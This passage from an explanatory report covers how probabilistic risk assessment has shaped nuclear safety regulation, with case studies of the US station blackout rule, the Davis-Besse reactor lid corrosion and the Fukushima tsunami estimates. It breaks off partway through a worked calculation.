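In 1988 the NRC also asked the owner of every licensed plant to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. These Individual Plant Examinations produced 74 PRAs covering 106 reactors. In *Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*, Markley (2001) passed EPRI's account of the results to the NRC's safety advisers.

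A risk study of one plant was a poor guide to the risks at another. At Arkansas Nuclear One, blackouts made up 34% of the calculated core damage frequency at one reactor and less than 4% at the other, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003).

The NRC itself compared five plants of different designs in detail in NUREG-1150. The work began in 1986 and was published in 1990, according to Smith (2022) in *U.S. Nuclear Industry Processes for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. EPRI used the results to estimate the risk to someone living within a mile of a plant. Depending on the plant, the chance of dying soon after a reactor accident was between one in 25 billion and one in 25 million per year. EPRI had raised the figures to allow for accidents the models might have missed.

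The uncertainty was also very large. Results available by 1988 put the chance that the containment would fail early in a severe accident at between 5% and 90%. Under the new rule, the NRC expected blackouts to damage the core 1.6 times in 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, blackouts would cause large releases between 0.8 and 14 times in a million reactor-years. The NRC's proposed guideline was less than one large release in a million reactor-years from all accidents combined, and Rubin concluded that nobody could say whether plants would meet it.

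In 1991 the NRC extended the examinations to hazards such as fires and earthquakes. About half the plants carried out a full PRA for earthquakes. The others used a simpler method to look for weak points, without calculating how often these would lead to core damage.

### What owners changed

One common problem was the seals on the main circulation pumps in pressurised-water reactors, which need a steady supply of cooling water. If a blackout stops that supply, the seals can leak, and the reactor then loses coolant as well as power. Some owners installed a way to supply the seals without the plant's normal power. At one plant, the PRA showed that a single set of seal-cooling equipment needed both emergency power circuits to work after a loss of the grid, and the owner redesigned it. Another owner fitted tougher seals, which cut the plant's calculated core damage frequency by 30%.

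One plant drew its cooling water from a lake on higher ground. Analysts found that a broken pipe could pour up to 100,000 gallons (about 380,000 litres) a minute into the turbine building basement. The water would disable the emergency pumps for both the steam generators and the reactor core, however many of them the plant had. It would also cut off the compressed air needed to close the valves that could slow the flood.

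The owner sealed openings in the walls up to a height of 20 feet (about 6 metres), strengthened watertight doors, redesigned the drains and installed water-level alarms. Staff also rewrote the emergency procedures and kept the air-dependent valves closed. According to EPRI, this reduced the calculated core damage frequency from flooding about 60-fold and the plant's total about 30-fold. Both figures can be right only if flooding, which a standard list of accidents had left out, had accounted for about 98% of the total.

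Other repairs were simpler. One two-reactor site linked the reactors' emergency power circuits so that each could supply the other, which cut the calculated frequency by 35%. A small generator for essential instruments then cut the remainder by 66%, leaving about 22% of the original figure. After the earthquake studies, owners bolted down equipment, moved electrical cabinets apart and secured cranes that might fall.

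EPRI reported that most plants reduced their earthquake risk in this way, but for other hazards it gave examples rather than counting the plants that had found weaknesses. It wrote the paper for the industry's lobby group, which wanted more risk-informed regulation, so the examples are probably among the most successful. The count for blackouts is firmer. Under the 1988 rule, operators made modifications at 72 of 108 reactors, including new generators, links between power circuits, and larger or additional batteries. Some plants only needed new procedures, such as switching off unnecessary equipment to make the batteries last longer.

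### Whether the rule met its targets

NRC staff later checked the rule by comparing the predictions the agency had made in 1988 with plant owners' PRAs, the modifications they had reported, and operating records up to 1998. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Report, “Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule”* (2000) pointed out that the staff could check the risk reduction only because the NRC had set a target in advance.

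| Measure | Expected | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors making modifications | 39 | 72 |
| Average reduction in core damage from blackouts, per 100,000 reactor-years | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Reactors with more than one such accident per 100,000 reactor-years | 54 of 100 | 40 of 108 |
| Cost to the industry and the NRC | $61.5 million | $237 million |

The cost was almost four times the estimate, mainly because owners installed 19 additional power supplies that the NRC had not expected. The staff estimated that these cost about $174 million by applying the price of one plant's generator to the others. Some owners had a commercial reason to buy them, because the NRC let them take an emergency generator out of service for longer while the reactor was running if an extra generator was available. The staff valued this flexibility at $50 million.

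To judge whether the money was well spent, the staff calculated the radiation dose averted per million dollars, measured in person-rem, the combined dose of everyone exposed. In 1988 they had expected 2,400 person-rem per million dollars, within a range of 700 to 5,000. The later figure was 954 after subtracting the $50 million, or about 750 without the subtraction. An earlier NRC calculation, using another method, had produced 211. The averted dose was itself an estimate based on models, since no accident had occurred in which anyone could measure it.

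The reported fall in risk has a more serious weakness, because the starting and finishing figures came from different models. Staff produced the starting figure in 1988 by sorting plants into groups and assuming that each plant could last two hours. The finishing figure came from PRAs that the owners produced between 1991 and 1994. Some of the fall may therefore reflect different methods and data. A 1997 NRC review also found that the PRAs for only 56 of 107 plants accounted for the rule's effects, so a low calculated risk at the other 51 was not evidence that the rule had worked.

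Other changes could also have reduced the risk. Faults at the plants themselves caused 0.087 losses of grid power per year in the records for 1968 to 1985, but only 0.04 in those for 1980 to 1996. However, eight plants may have underestimated how often they would lose grid power by a factor of 2 to 39, which would make their blackout risk look smaller than it was.

Comparisons within a single plant's model are more convincing, because only the equipment or procedure in question changes. Adding a generator cut the total calculated core damage frequency by 43% to 47% at the second Arkansas reactor, and switching off unnecessary battery loads cut it by 17% at Monticello in Minnesota. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists called such comparisons "absolutely meaningless" because, he said, analysts could so easily alter the inputs. The NRC replied that owners had changed their models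 to match real modifications. Lochbaum did agree that the rule had contributed significantly to safety.

The evidence on generators does not depend on a calculated core damage frequency. Before the rule, only 11 of 78 plants surveyed had a formal programme for keeping their generators reliable, and afterwards every plant had one. The number of plants whose generators averaged below 95% reliability fell from 11 of 78 to 3 of 102, although the two surveys measured reliability slightly differently. However, the NRC's contractors found no trend in generator performance between 1987 and 1998.

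Many plants also had trouble meeting the stricter generator reliability target of 97.5%. Of 44 plants that had committed to it, about 36 met it if analysts ignored time spent on maintenance while the reactor was running, but only 8 did if they counted that time. The lower count is more relevant because a generator taken apart for maintenance cannot supply power. At about 60 plants, a drop in reliability from 97.5% to 95% could add at least one core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years, about a third of the average benefit credited to the rule. The advisory committee warned that incorrect reliability calculations were eroding some of the safety gains.

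### Hurricane Andrew and the new generators

In August 1992 Hurricane Andrew passed directly over Turkey Point, a two-reactor plant in Florida, and cut it off from the grid for about six and a half days. The reactors originally shared two main emergency generators, each rated at 2,850 kilowatts, with five smaller diesels in reserve. Because of the blackout rule, the owner had added two more main generators of 3,095 kilowatts each.

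Water damage to the switching equipment put all five reserve diesels out of use. About three and a half days into the emergency, one of the original generators stopped and stayed off for two and a half hours. The plant then needed about 3,400 kilowatts, which without the new generators would have put the one remaining original generator 19% over its rating. The NRC judged that, unless operators had quickly reduced the load, this generator would most likely have failed too, leaving the plant with no AC power until the other restarted.

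This is close to the strongest kind of evidence for risk modelling, because PRA helped produce the rule that led the owner to buy the new generators. The generators probably prevented a blackout, but the evidence doesn't show that they prevented a core melt. Operators might have reduced the load in time, and days after shutdown the fuel was producing much less heat, so the plant might well have survived two and a half hours without power.

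Some of the other equipment that owners relied on to meet the rule would not have worked when needed. In 1997 operators at Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, tried to start their blackout generator six hours into a partial loss of the grid. It failed because its supporting equipment drew power from a supply that had been dead for hours. The following year, staff at Indian Point 2 in New York found that two backup gas turbines could not connect to a circuit that had no power. Earlier tests had connected them only to live circuits, but in a blackout every AC circuit they were meant to supply would be dead.

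## Risk estimates in everyday US nuclear regulation, and the Davis-Besse failure

The station blackout rule dealt with one kind of accident, but from the mid-1980s the NRC also brought risk estimates into routine decisions, such as how long an owner may keep a generator out of service and how seriously to treat a fault that an inspector finds. In 2001 NRC staff used such an estimate when they let the owner of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, postpone an inspection. When workers carried it out, they found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid to a thin inner lining.

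### The safety goals

To use risk estimates in decisions, the NRC had to say how much risk was acceptable, which it did in a 1986 policy statement with two numerical goals. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the goals came to 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year. EPRI's highest estimate of the early-death risk at the five plants in NUREG-1150 was one in 25 million per year, about a twelfth of the first goal.

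Checking a plant against these goals takes a full Level 3 PRA, so NRC staff adopted two simpler substitutes: a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a frequency of one in 100,000 per reactor-year for large early releases, which could kill people nearby before they had time to leave. A plant expected to have one large early release in 100,000 years meets the early-death goal if the release would kill no more than one in 20 residents within a mile. A plant expected to have core damage once in 10,000 years meets the cancer goal if the accident would give the average resident within ten miles no more than a one in 50 chance of a fatal cancer. The goals are not legally binding.

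### How PRA entered routine decisions

The NRC's Maintenance Rule, issued in 1991 and in force from 1996, made plant owners track how reliably their important equipment performed. An amendment later required them to assess and manage the added risk before taking equipment out of service. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), summarises the industry's numerical guidance for doing this. An owner should take precautions if a job adds between one in a million and one in 100,000 to the probability of core damage, and should not go ahead if it adds more.

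In a 1995 policy statement, the commissioners called for more use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as methods and data allowed and as a complement to deterministic analysis and defence in depth. One purpose was to "reduce unnecessary conservatism" in existing requirements. Staff could also use PRA to argue for new requirements, but these had to pass the Backfit Rule, under which the NRC must usually show that a new requirement for existing plants would improve safety substantially and enough to justify its cost. Owners' requests to relax requirements did not have to pass that test, so it was easier to use PRA to loosen a requirement than to add one.

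Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued in 1998, explains how to judge such requests. A change to a plant's licence should comply with the regulations, preserve defence in depth, keep enough safety margin, increase risk only slightly, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. The guide sets numerical limits only for the increase in risk. In 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which uses similar limits to sort inspectors' findings into four colours. A worse colour leads to more inspections and attention from more senior officials.

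| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Response to an owner's request | Colour of an inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | NRC usually approves | Green |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | NRC considers it, with further analysis | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | NRC usually refuses | Yellow |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | NRC usually refuses | Red |

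### A generator out of service for two weeks

An example with invented numbers shows how the limits work. An owner overhauls an emergency diesel generator every two years, and wants to start doing this while the reactor is running instead of during a refuelling shutdown. The plant's core damage frequency is normally 2 in 100,000 per year, and rises to 8 in 100,000 while the generator is in pieces. A 14-day overhaul therefore adds

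(0.00008 − 0.00002) × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.0000023

or 2.3 in a million to the probability of core damage. Spread over two years, the average increase is about 1.15 in a million per year. This is just above the lowest band, so the NRC would consider the request but want more analysis. If the crew could finish in 12 days, the average would fall just below one in a million.

The result depends heavily on the averaging. During the overhaul, the plant's risk is 6 in 100,000 per year above normal, six times the level at which the NRC would usually refuse a permanent change. Averaging is reasonable because two weeks at a higher risk are less dangerous than a year of it, but it can hide short periods of high risk. A separate NRC guide on how long equipment may be out of service therefore also limited the added risk from each outage. At the time of GAO's report the limit was 5 in 10 million, and this crew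 would have had to finish in three days to meet it. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of having the generator available during refuelling, when a loss of power can also damage the fuel.

### The cracking warnings of 2001

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor was a steel cap 18 feet (5.5 metres) across and 6 inches (15 centimetres) thick, with a stainless-steel lining. Sixty-nine vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it and held the control rods. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel.

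Engineers had known since the 1980s that nozzles made of this alloy could crack. They worried more about cracks that ran around a nozzle than about cracks that ran along it, because the pressure inside the reactor could snap off a nozzle weakened in this way and leave a hole in the lid. In spring 2001, inspections at Oconee in South Carolina revealed large cracks running around nozzles. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the reactor shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

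All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had leaking nozzles, and three had cracks running around the nozzles. Davis-Besse's licence conditions allowed no leakage through the nozzles, so the NRC could have ordered a shutdown if it had established that there was a leak. NRC staff decided that leaks elsewhere did not prove one at Davis-Besse, and getting proof would have required shutting the reactor down to inspect it.

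In September NRC staff judged that continued operation met only one of the five principles in Regulatory Guide 1.174, compliance with the regulations. They drafted an order to shut the plant down. At the end of November FirstEnergy offered to bring the shutdown forward to 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler, and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". Other staff thought the operator would help, but later learned that the operator would have other duties.

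On 28 November Brian Sheron, the main decision-maker, asked his staff whether they could accept the February date. Three of them objected. Sheron then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until then, and nobody did. The second question was harder for the objectors because, without the inspection they were asking for, they could not show that the plant was dangerous. The NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer and dropped the order. Long, one of the three, later complained to the commissioners in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* that various parties had misdescribed the disagreement.

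### The estimate behind the delay

NRC staff multiplied the yearly frequency of a nozzle breaking off by the probability that core damage would follow:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

The probability of core damage came from FirstEnergy and was close to the 0.0025 in the NRC's model of the plant. The frequency of nozzle breaks had a much weaker basis. Owners of five similar reactors had found 16 leaking nozzles in about 15 reactor-years, or 1.1 leaks per reactor-year. FirstEnergy assumed that its past inspections would have caught most leaks, and estimated that a nozzle would break off about once in 390 years. NRC staff gave no credit for those inspections and arrived at once in 29 years. They then reduced this to once in 50 years, calling the lower frequency a better "best estimate". GAO's consultants later interviewed about a dozen people involved and were given four different sources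 for the figure.

The delay lasted seven weeks, or 0.13 of a year, so it added about 7 in a million to the probability of core damage. Staff rounded this increase down to 5 in a million.

FirstEnergy also left out of its calculation the four nozzles at the centre of the lid, because its engineers thought they were not susceptible to cracks running around them. The inspection later found three central nozzles cracked through, and one of these had also begun to crack around its circumference, which is more dangerous.

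### The cavity in the reactor lid

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002. Workers removed about 900 pounds (400 kilograms) of boric acid deposits from the lid and found three leaking nozzles, about as many as NRC staff had expected. Beside one of them was a cavity the size of a pineapple. Over an area of 16.5 square inches (106 square centimetres), only the lid's lining, about 0.2 inches (5 millimetres) thick, held in the coolant. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the lid would have held for another 2 to 13 months. Repairs and preparations for restarting the plant took two years and cost about $640 million.

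NRC staff had assumed that leaking water would turn to steam at once and leave dry boric acid crystals, which do not corrode steel. But some of the acid had stayed wet underneath the crystals. In 1998, EPRI had published a report on tests in which acid dripping onto steel at the temperature of the lid corroded it quickly. An NRC official said staff had not considered the tests because EPRI had never formally submitted the report. EPRI said it had not submitted the report because the NRC charges a fee.

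In a 1994 memo, NRC staff wrote that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. FirstEnergy later concluded that the nozzle beside the cavity had probably been leaking for six to eight years. The memo was roughly right about the speed, but the NRC had no routine inspection that would have shown how long a nozzle had been leaking.

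People at the plant had seen signs of the damage. Staff had removed 15 buckets of boric acid from the air-cooling ducts, and a Davis-Besse engineer had shown the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of rust streaks on the lid. The inspector did not realise what the streaks meant and did not report them. The leak was hard to detect because it was probably about one fortieth of the unexplained leakage the licence allowed.

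Risk-informed oversight may have made the corrosion harder to catch. The NRC concentrated its inspections on the equipment it considered most important to safety. In 2000 it dropped its procedure for checking plants' corrosion programmes, which inspectors had rarely used because other work had higher priority. French regulators required thorough inspections of the nozzles, and plant operators found it cheaper to replace the lids when cracks appeared. Japan replaced its most vulnerable lids before anyone had found cracks in them. Frequent inspections and a new lid would probably have prevented the damage at Davis-Besse without anyone having to estimate how likely it was.

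The NRC had also failed to learn from an earlier incident at the same plant. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and an operator misread the water level and interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9% power, and a supervisor closed the valve after 20 minutes. The NRC and the manufacturer both investigated but did not tell other plants how to respond correctly, and the crew at Three Mile Island made the same mistake 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident.

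### The recalculated risk

Two more faults came to light later in 2002. After a serious leak, emergency pumps first draw water from a tank, then reuse the water that has spilled into the containment and collected in a pit called the sump. At Davis-Besse, loose paint and other debris could have blocked the sump and wrecked the high-pressure pumps. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) recalculated the risk with all of these faults included. A precursor is a real event or fault that raised the probability of core damage without causing it.

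| Faults counted | Period | Added probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked nozzles | 6 weeks | 6 in a million |
| Cracked nozzles | 1 year | 50 in a million |
| Cracked nozzles and corroded lid | 1 year | 600 in a million |
| Nozzles, lid, sump and pumps | 1 year | 6,000 in a million |

The first row is close to the 5 in a million that staff had used in 2001. They had estimated the danger from a broken nozzle fairly well, but this was a very small part of the danger at the plant. If the total risk is spread evenly over the year, seven weeks of operation added about 800 in a million, more than 100 times the figure used in the decision. The true figure for those weeks was probably higher, because the corrosion was getting worse. The analysts' recalculated total ranged from about 2,000 to 30,000 in a million, depending on their assumptions.

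The faults were much more dangerous together than apart. With a sound lid, the sump and pump faults would each have added only a few in a million to the risk, because the reactor was unlikely to leak. The corroded lid made a leak far more likely, and the plant would then have needed the sump and pumps. The Reactor Oversight Process normally rates faults one at a time. According to the NRC (2004), the lid received a red finding, the sump a yellow and the pumps a white. Nobody could have worked out the combined risk from those three colours. Only four events since 1979, including the accident at Three Mile Island, had a higher calculated risk than the three faults together.

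### GAO's criticism and the NRC's reply

GAO criticised the 2001 estimate because it ignored corrosion, had no uncertainty range and exceeded the NRC's limits. The NRC (2004) disputed the criticisms about corrosion and the limits but did not address the one about uncertainty.

The NRC had the better argument about the limits. GAO had compared the yearly rate, 54 in a million, with the limit of 10 in a million. The NRC replied that this was the risk of running for a whole year without an inspection, which nobody had proposed. Averaged over the year, the delay added about 5 in a million. This is the same averaging as in the generator example, and it makes sense for a seven-week delay, although GAO's consultants called it "at best unusual". However, an increase of 5 in a million still put the request in the middle band, where staff are supposed to do further analysis, and the other four principles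 still applied.

The missing uncertainty range was a more serious problem. According to GAO's consultants, the NRC believed its results were accurate "to within a factor of 2 or 3", but did not explain why. If the unrounded figure of 7 in a million was too low by a factor of two, the risk was above the limit even with the NRC's averaging. There was good reason to expect errors of that size, since the estimated frequency of a broken nozzle changed 13-fold depending on whether analysts gave credit for past inspections.

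On corrosion, the NRC replied that any risk assessment depends on complete and accurate information from the owner. Its staff had understood that FirstEnergy had cleaned the lid, and similar plants had shown only small, dry deposits. The NRC added that a shutdown in December would have revealed the same cavity, which is true. The delay did not cause most of the damage, but it kept the plant running with the cavity for seven more weeks.

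NRC officials also disagreed about how much the estimate had mattered. Some said they had relied largely on it, and one had ignored it. Sheron called it a "calibration point" that would have mattered only if it had been extreme. The NRC did not write down the reasons for its decision until a year later, and GAO could not tell from the records whether the decision had been reasonable. GAO recommended that the NRC develop specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC refused, arguing that it already had enough guidance and that weighing probabilities with other factors was a strength.

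The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency's chairman replied for the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted part of one of the Inspector General's five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The Inspector General's office told ENR, a construction magazine, that it had not concluded that staff sacrificed public safety. NIRS, an antinuclear group, accused the agency of knowingly violating its own safety policies. GAO found no records that could confirm or refute the financial motive.

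### A wrong number and a misused one

The estimate was wrong because it left out most of the plant's risk. Better statistics would not have fixed this, because an uncertainty range for broken nozzles does not account for corrosion that nobody has modelled. Staff could have included the corrosion if they had known about the published tests and the rust, but the sump and pump faults had not yet been discovered.

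The misuse was a separate mistake, and staff could have avoided it with what they knew in 2001. At 1.1 leaks a year, they should have expected one or two new leaks at Davis-Besse since its last refuelling in April 2000. If the average was 1.5, there was a 78% chance of at least one. One of FirstEnergy's estimates was about nine leaking nozzles. The licence conditions allowed no leaks. Staff therefore accepted a probability as a reason to let the reactor run, but did not treat the high probability of a leak as evidence that it was violating a fixed requirement. If they had enforced the requirement, workers would have found the cavity seven weeks earlier, even though no one had modelled the corrosion.

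GAO's consultants reported that a senior official saw a legal difficulty in ordering a shutdown without being certain that there were cracks. The NRC later said there had been no legal objection to the draft order.

### The Union of Concerned Scientists' critique

The Davis-Besse failure illustrated several weaknesses in risk studies that the Union of Concerned Scientists had described in 2000. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade*, David Lochbaum argued that the studies assumed plants met all safety requirements, had no design faults and did not deteriorate with age, and that reactor vessels could not fail. He also thought that analysts underestimated human error and were wrong to ignore the spent fuel stored at each site. Plant owners were using the results to seek looser requirements, so he wanted the NRC to set minimum standards for the studies.

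The 2005 recalculation shows how large such errors can be. The NRC's standard model of Davis-Besse put the frequency of a medium-sized leak at 4 in 100,000 per year. Accounting for the plant's actual condition raised the figure to about 1.5 in 100, almost 400 times higher. The model put the sump's chance of failing when needed at 5 in 100,000, but the NRC now estimated it at 20% after a large leak. The high-pressure pumps had been unable to cope with debris since the plant started up.

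This critique has partial answers. Failure rates come largely from operating records, so they partly reflect ageing, poor design and mistakes, though only as an average across many plants. Analysts can also add faults to a model once someone finds them, as the NRC did in 2005. By 2004 the agency had issued guidance on judging whether a PRA was good enough for regulatory decisions, which addressed part of the complaint about standards. GAO's consultants wanted the NRC to use PRA better and did not suggest abandoning it. They believed that a proper analysis that included corrosion would have clearly supported shutting Davis-Besse down promptly.

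The 1995 policy kept the fixed requirements because the models are incomplete. This is a good reason to use both methods, but the fixed requirements can only make up for gaps in the models if staff enforce them even when a risk estimate looks reassuring. The NRC was also slow to improve the models. After Davis-Besse, its task force recommended a review of methods for analysing parts with no moving components, such as reactor vessels. By 2004 the agency had postponed the review indefinitely for lack of resources.

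### PRA after the 2025 reform order

PRA now has a larger role in routine licensing than it had in 2001. The country has fewer than 100 operating reactors, and NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* shows that by September 2025 the agency had approved applications for 65 reactors to keep some equipment out of service for longer, up to 30 days, based on a real-time risk calculation. It had also approved applications for 67 reactors to vary how they treat equipment according to its importance to risk.

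In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a reform of the NRC, including a revision of the Reactor Oversight Process to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had already required a review of inspections. In June 2025 NRC staff sent the commissioners proposals that responded to both the order and the act.

The industry has used the order to argue against a measure that is not based on PRA. Riti (2026), writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, asked the NRC in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* to stop counting "unplanned scrams with complications", which are unexpected reactor shutdowns in which something else also goes wrong. Riti argues that the NRC already counts and inspects every unexpected shutdown, and that nobody could tie the measure's threshold to a change in core damage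 frequency. The duplication argument is reasonable. The lack of a link to PRA is a weaker reason to drop the measure, because the Three Mile Island accident began with a shutdown of this kind and followed a sequence that the PRA of the time had not modelled.

The new licensing rule for reactors, 10 CFR Part 53, gives risk assessment a more prominent place. The NRC completed it in March 2026, more than a year before the legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) describes PRA as central to the new rule, whereas it mostly supplements other analysis under the older Parts 50 and 52. But the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* explains that applicants may instead use another systematic method of evaluating risk, or combine the two. They must still show what could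 go wrong and how the design would protect the public with enough margin.

Part 53 is also optional. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that applicants can still apply under Part 50 or Part 52, which the NRC has separately proposed to modernise in response to the executive order. How much a new reactor's licence depends on PRA will therefore vary with the rule its developer chooses and, under Part 53, with the method of analysis.

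## Fukushima: a tsunami risk left out of the regulated design

Before 2011, Japanese regulators relied on PRA much less than the NRC did, and no rule required anyone to calculate the risk that a tsunami would damage a reactor. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the defences of Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated three years earlier that a tsunami about as high as this one was possible.

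### How Japan regulated before 2011

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated the plants and was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Its reviews were mainly deterministic. Owners identified the worst earthquake and tsunami that the evidence seemed to support and showed that the plant would survive them. A 1990 design guide told reviewers that they need not consider a long loss of all AC power, on the assumption that crews would soon restore the grid or the generators. The NRC had issued its station blackout rule two years earlier.

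Japan did not require plant owners to prepare for accidents beyond those their plants were designed to withstand. From 1992 the government encouraged owners to use PRA for this, but the resulting measures covered only failures that began inside the plant. The *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) of the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations gives several reasons. Earthquakes were the only external hazard for which Japan had an established PRA method. The periodic safety reviews put no pressure on owners to extend their analysis. Some people suggested extending it anyway, but staff were busy rechecking the plants' resistance to earthquakes.

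That recheck followed a revised guide of September 2006, which added an explicit requirement on tsunamis. TEPCO submitted an interim report in March 2008 and left the tsunami reassessment for the final report. It had not submitted it for Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami struck.

### The tsunami estimates

Most of the history below comes from TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011). Heights are in metres above the harbour's reference level. The main buildings of the four worst-damaged reactors stood on ground at 10 metres, and the seawater pumps stood at 4 metres.

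| Date | Height | Who knew | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 | TEPCO and the government | Adopted as the design height |
| 2002 | 5.4 to 5.7 | TEPCO and NISA | TEPCO raised pumps and made some buildings watertight |
| 2008 | Nearly 16 | TEPCO; NISA from March 2011 | TEPCO asked engineers to review the method |
| 2009 | 5.4 to 6.1 | TEPCO | TEPCO made further changes to match |
| 11 March 2011 | 14 to 15 | – | Actual flood level around the main buildings |

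The first figure came from the tsunami that crossed the Pacific after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The second came from a February 2002 method by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that started from earthquakes known to have struck each part of the coast. In July 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, a deep trough offshore, including the stretch off Fukushima, where no such tsunami was on record. TEPCO did not change the design height. The Society took up the warning in its research on probabilistic methods, due to start in 2003.

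TEPCO's engineers worked on those methods too, and in July 2006 they presented *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* at a conference in Miami. The paper stated that a tsunami might exceed the height a plant was designed for. The engineers used a logic tree, in which analysts list competing assumptions, such as where earthquakes can occur, and give each a weight. The output is a curve showing how often waves of each height are likely to occur. *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis*, by Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama, describes weights based partly on a questionnaire sent to earthquake and tsunami experts. TEPCO's engineers had not yet worked out how to calculate the chance of core damage from wave heights, and their paper did not change the plant's design.

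TEPCO's simpler 2008 calculation assumed an earthquake off Fukushima like the one that devastated the Sanriku coast, farther north, in 1896. Japan Press Weekly's *TEPCO was aware of a possible large tsunami in Fukushima* (2011) gives the assumed magnitude as 8.3 and the resulting wave as nearly 16 metres. Earlier press reports had said 10 metres, which would still have reached the ground on which the main buildings stood. TEPCO asked the Society to review the earthquake models and built no new defences in the meantime. A spokesman later told Nuclear Engineering International that the calculation had been a voluntary trial "without reasonable wave source models" (*TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*).

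This defence has some merit. The 2011 earthquake released about 11 times as much energy as the one TEPCO had assumed, so the calculation came close to the right height but assumed the wrong earthquake. But TEPCO received a second warning late in 2008, when Kenji Satake, a seismologist who had helped to develop the logic-tree method, sent the company a draft paper on the Jogan tsunami, which struck the same coast in the year 869. In June 2009 another tsunami expert told a government panel that it was "unacceptable" to leave Jogan out. TEPCO discussed the Jogan tsunami with NISA that summer, then surveyed the coast for sand the wave had left and found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture.

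TEPCO showed NISA its higher estimates on 7 March 2011, in a meeting that lasted 30 to 40 minutes. A NISA official quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) said the agency had begun to look seriously at tsunami dangers only in late 2010.

### How one flood disabled the backup power

The earthquake cut every grid connection to the plant, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later and flooded most of the main building area to a depth of 4 to 5 metres, according to TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*. Most of the generators were in basements, and most were cooled using seawater pumps, which also flooded.

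Twelve of the plant's 13 generators stopped supplying power. Two of the 12 still worked after the pumps were lost, because they were air-cooled and stood above the floodwater in the basement, but the flood had ruined the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. The thirteenth, also air-cooled, stood on higher ground by Units 5 and 6. Its switchgear stayed dry, and it kept supplying both reactors. The flood also disabled the battery power at Units 1, 2 and 4, which left operators without most of their instruments.

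As in the two-generator example, the generators shared a cause of failure, so the chance of losing all 12 was roughly the chance of a wave high enough to reach them. Adding more generators in the same basements would have made almost no difference, but moving a few generators and their switchgear uphill might have saved the plant.

The crews were also poorly prepared. TEPCO had not trained them for a loss of all AC power at several reactors at once. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) reports that they borrowed torches from nearby homes to read the gauges. At Unit 3, operators shut down a working emergency pump before they had another source of water ready, and the reactor then received no water for more than six hours. The Investigation Committee contrasted this with Fukushima Daini, a sister plant, where staff generally tested the next source before switching. Daini's work was easier because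 it still had a grid connection, but the committee considered the response at Daiichi inadequate even allowing for that.

### Whether a required risk assessment would have helped

One reading of the accident is that it happened because Japan left risk modelling optional. James Acton and Mark Hibbs argued more broadly, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012), that the plant would have survived if TEPCO had upgraded it in line with the best practice of the time. They also thought it "conceivable" that TEPCO and NISA would have foreseen a massive tsunami if they had followed international standards.

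A rough calculation supports this reading. According to *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*, a Japanese news report, the Headquarters estimated in 2002 that the seabed near the trench produced a tsunami once every 530 years. Suppose an analyst had given a weight of 50% to the claim that this could happen off Fukushima, and assumed that one such tsunami in ten would flood the plant and damage a core. Both of these figures are invented. The result is:

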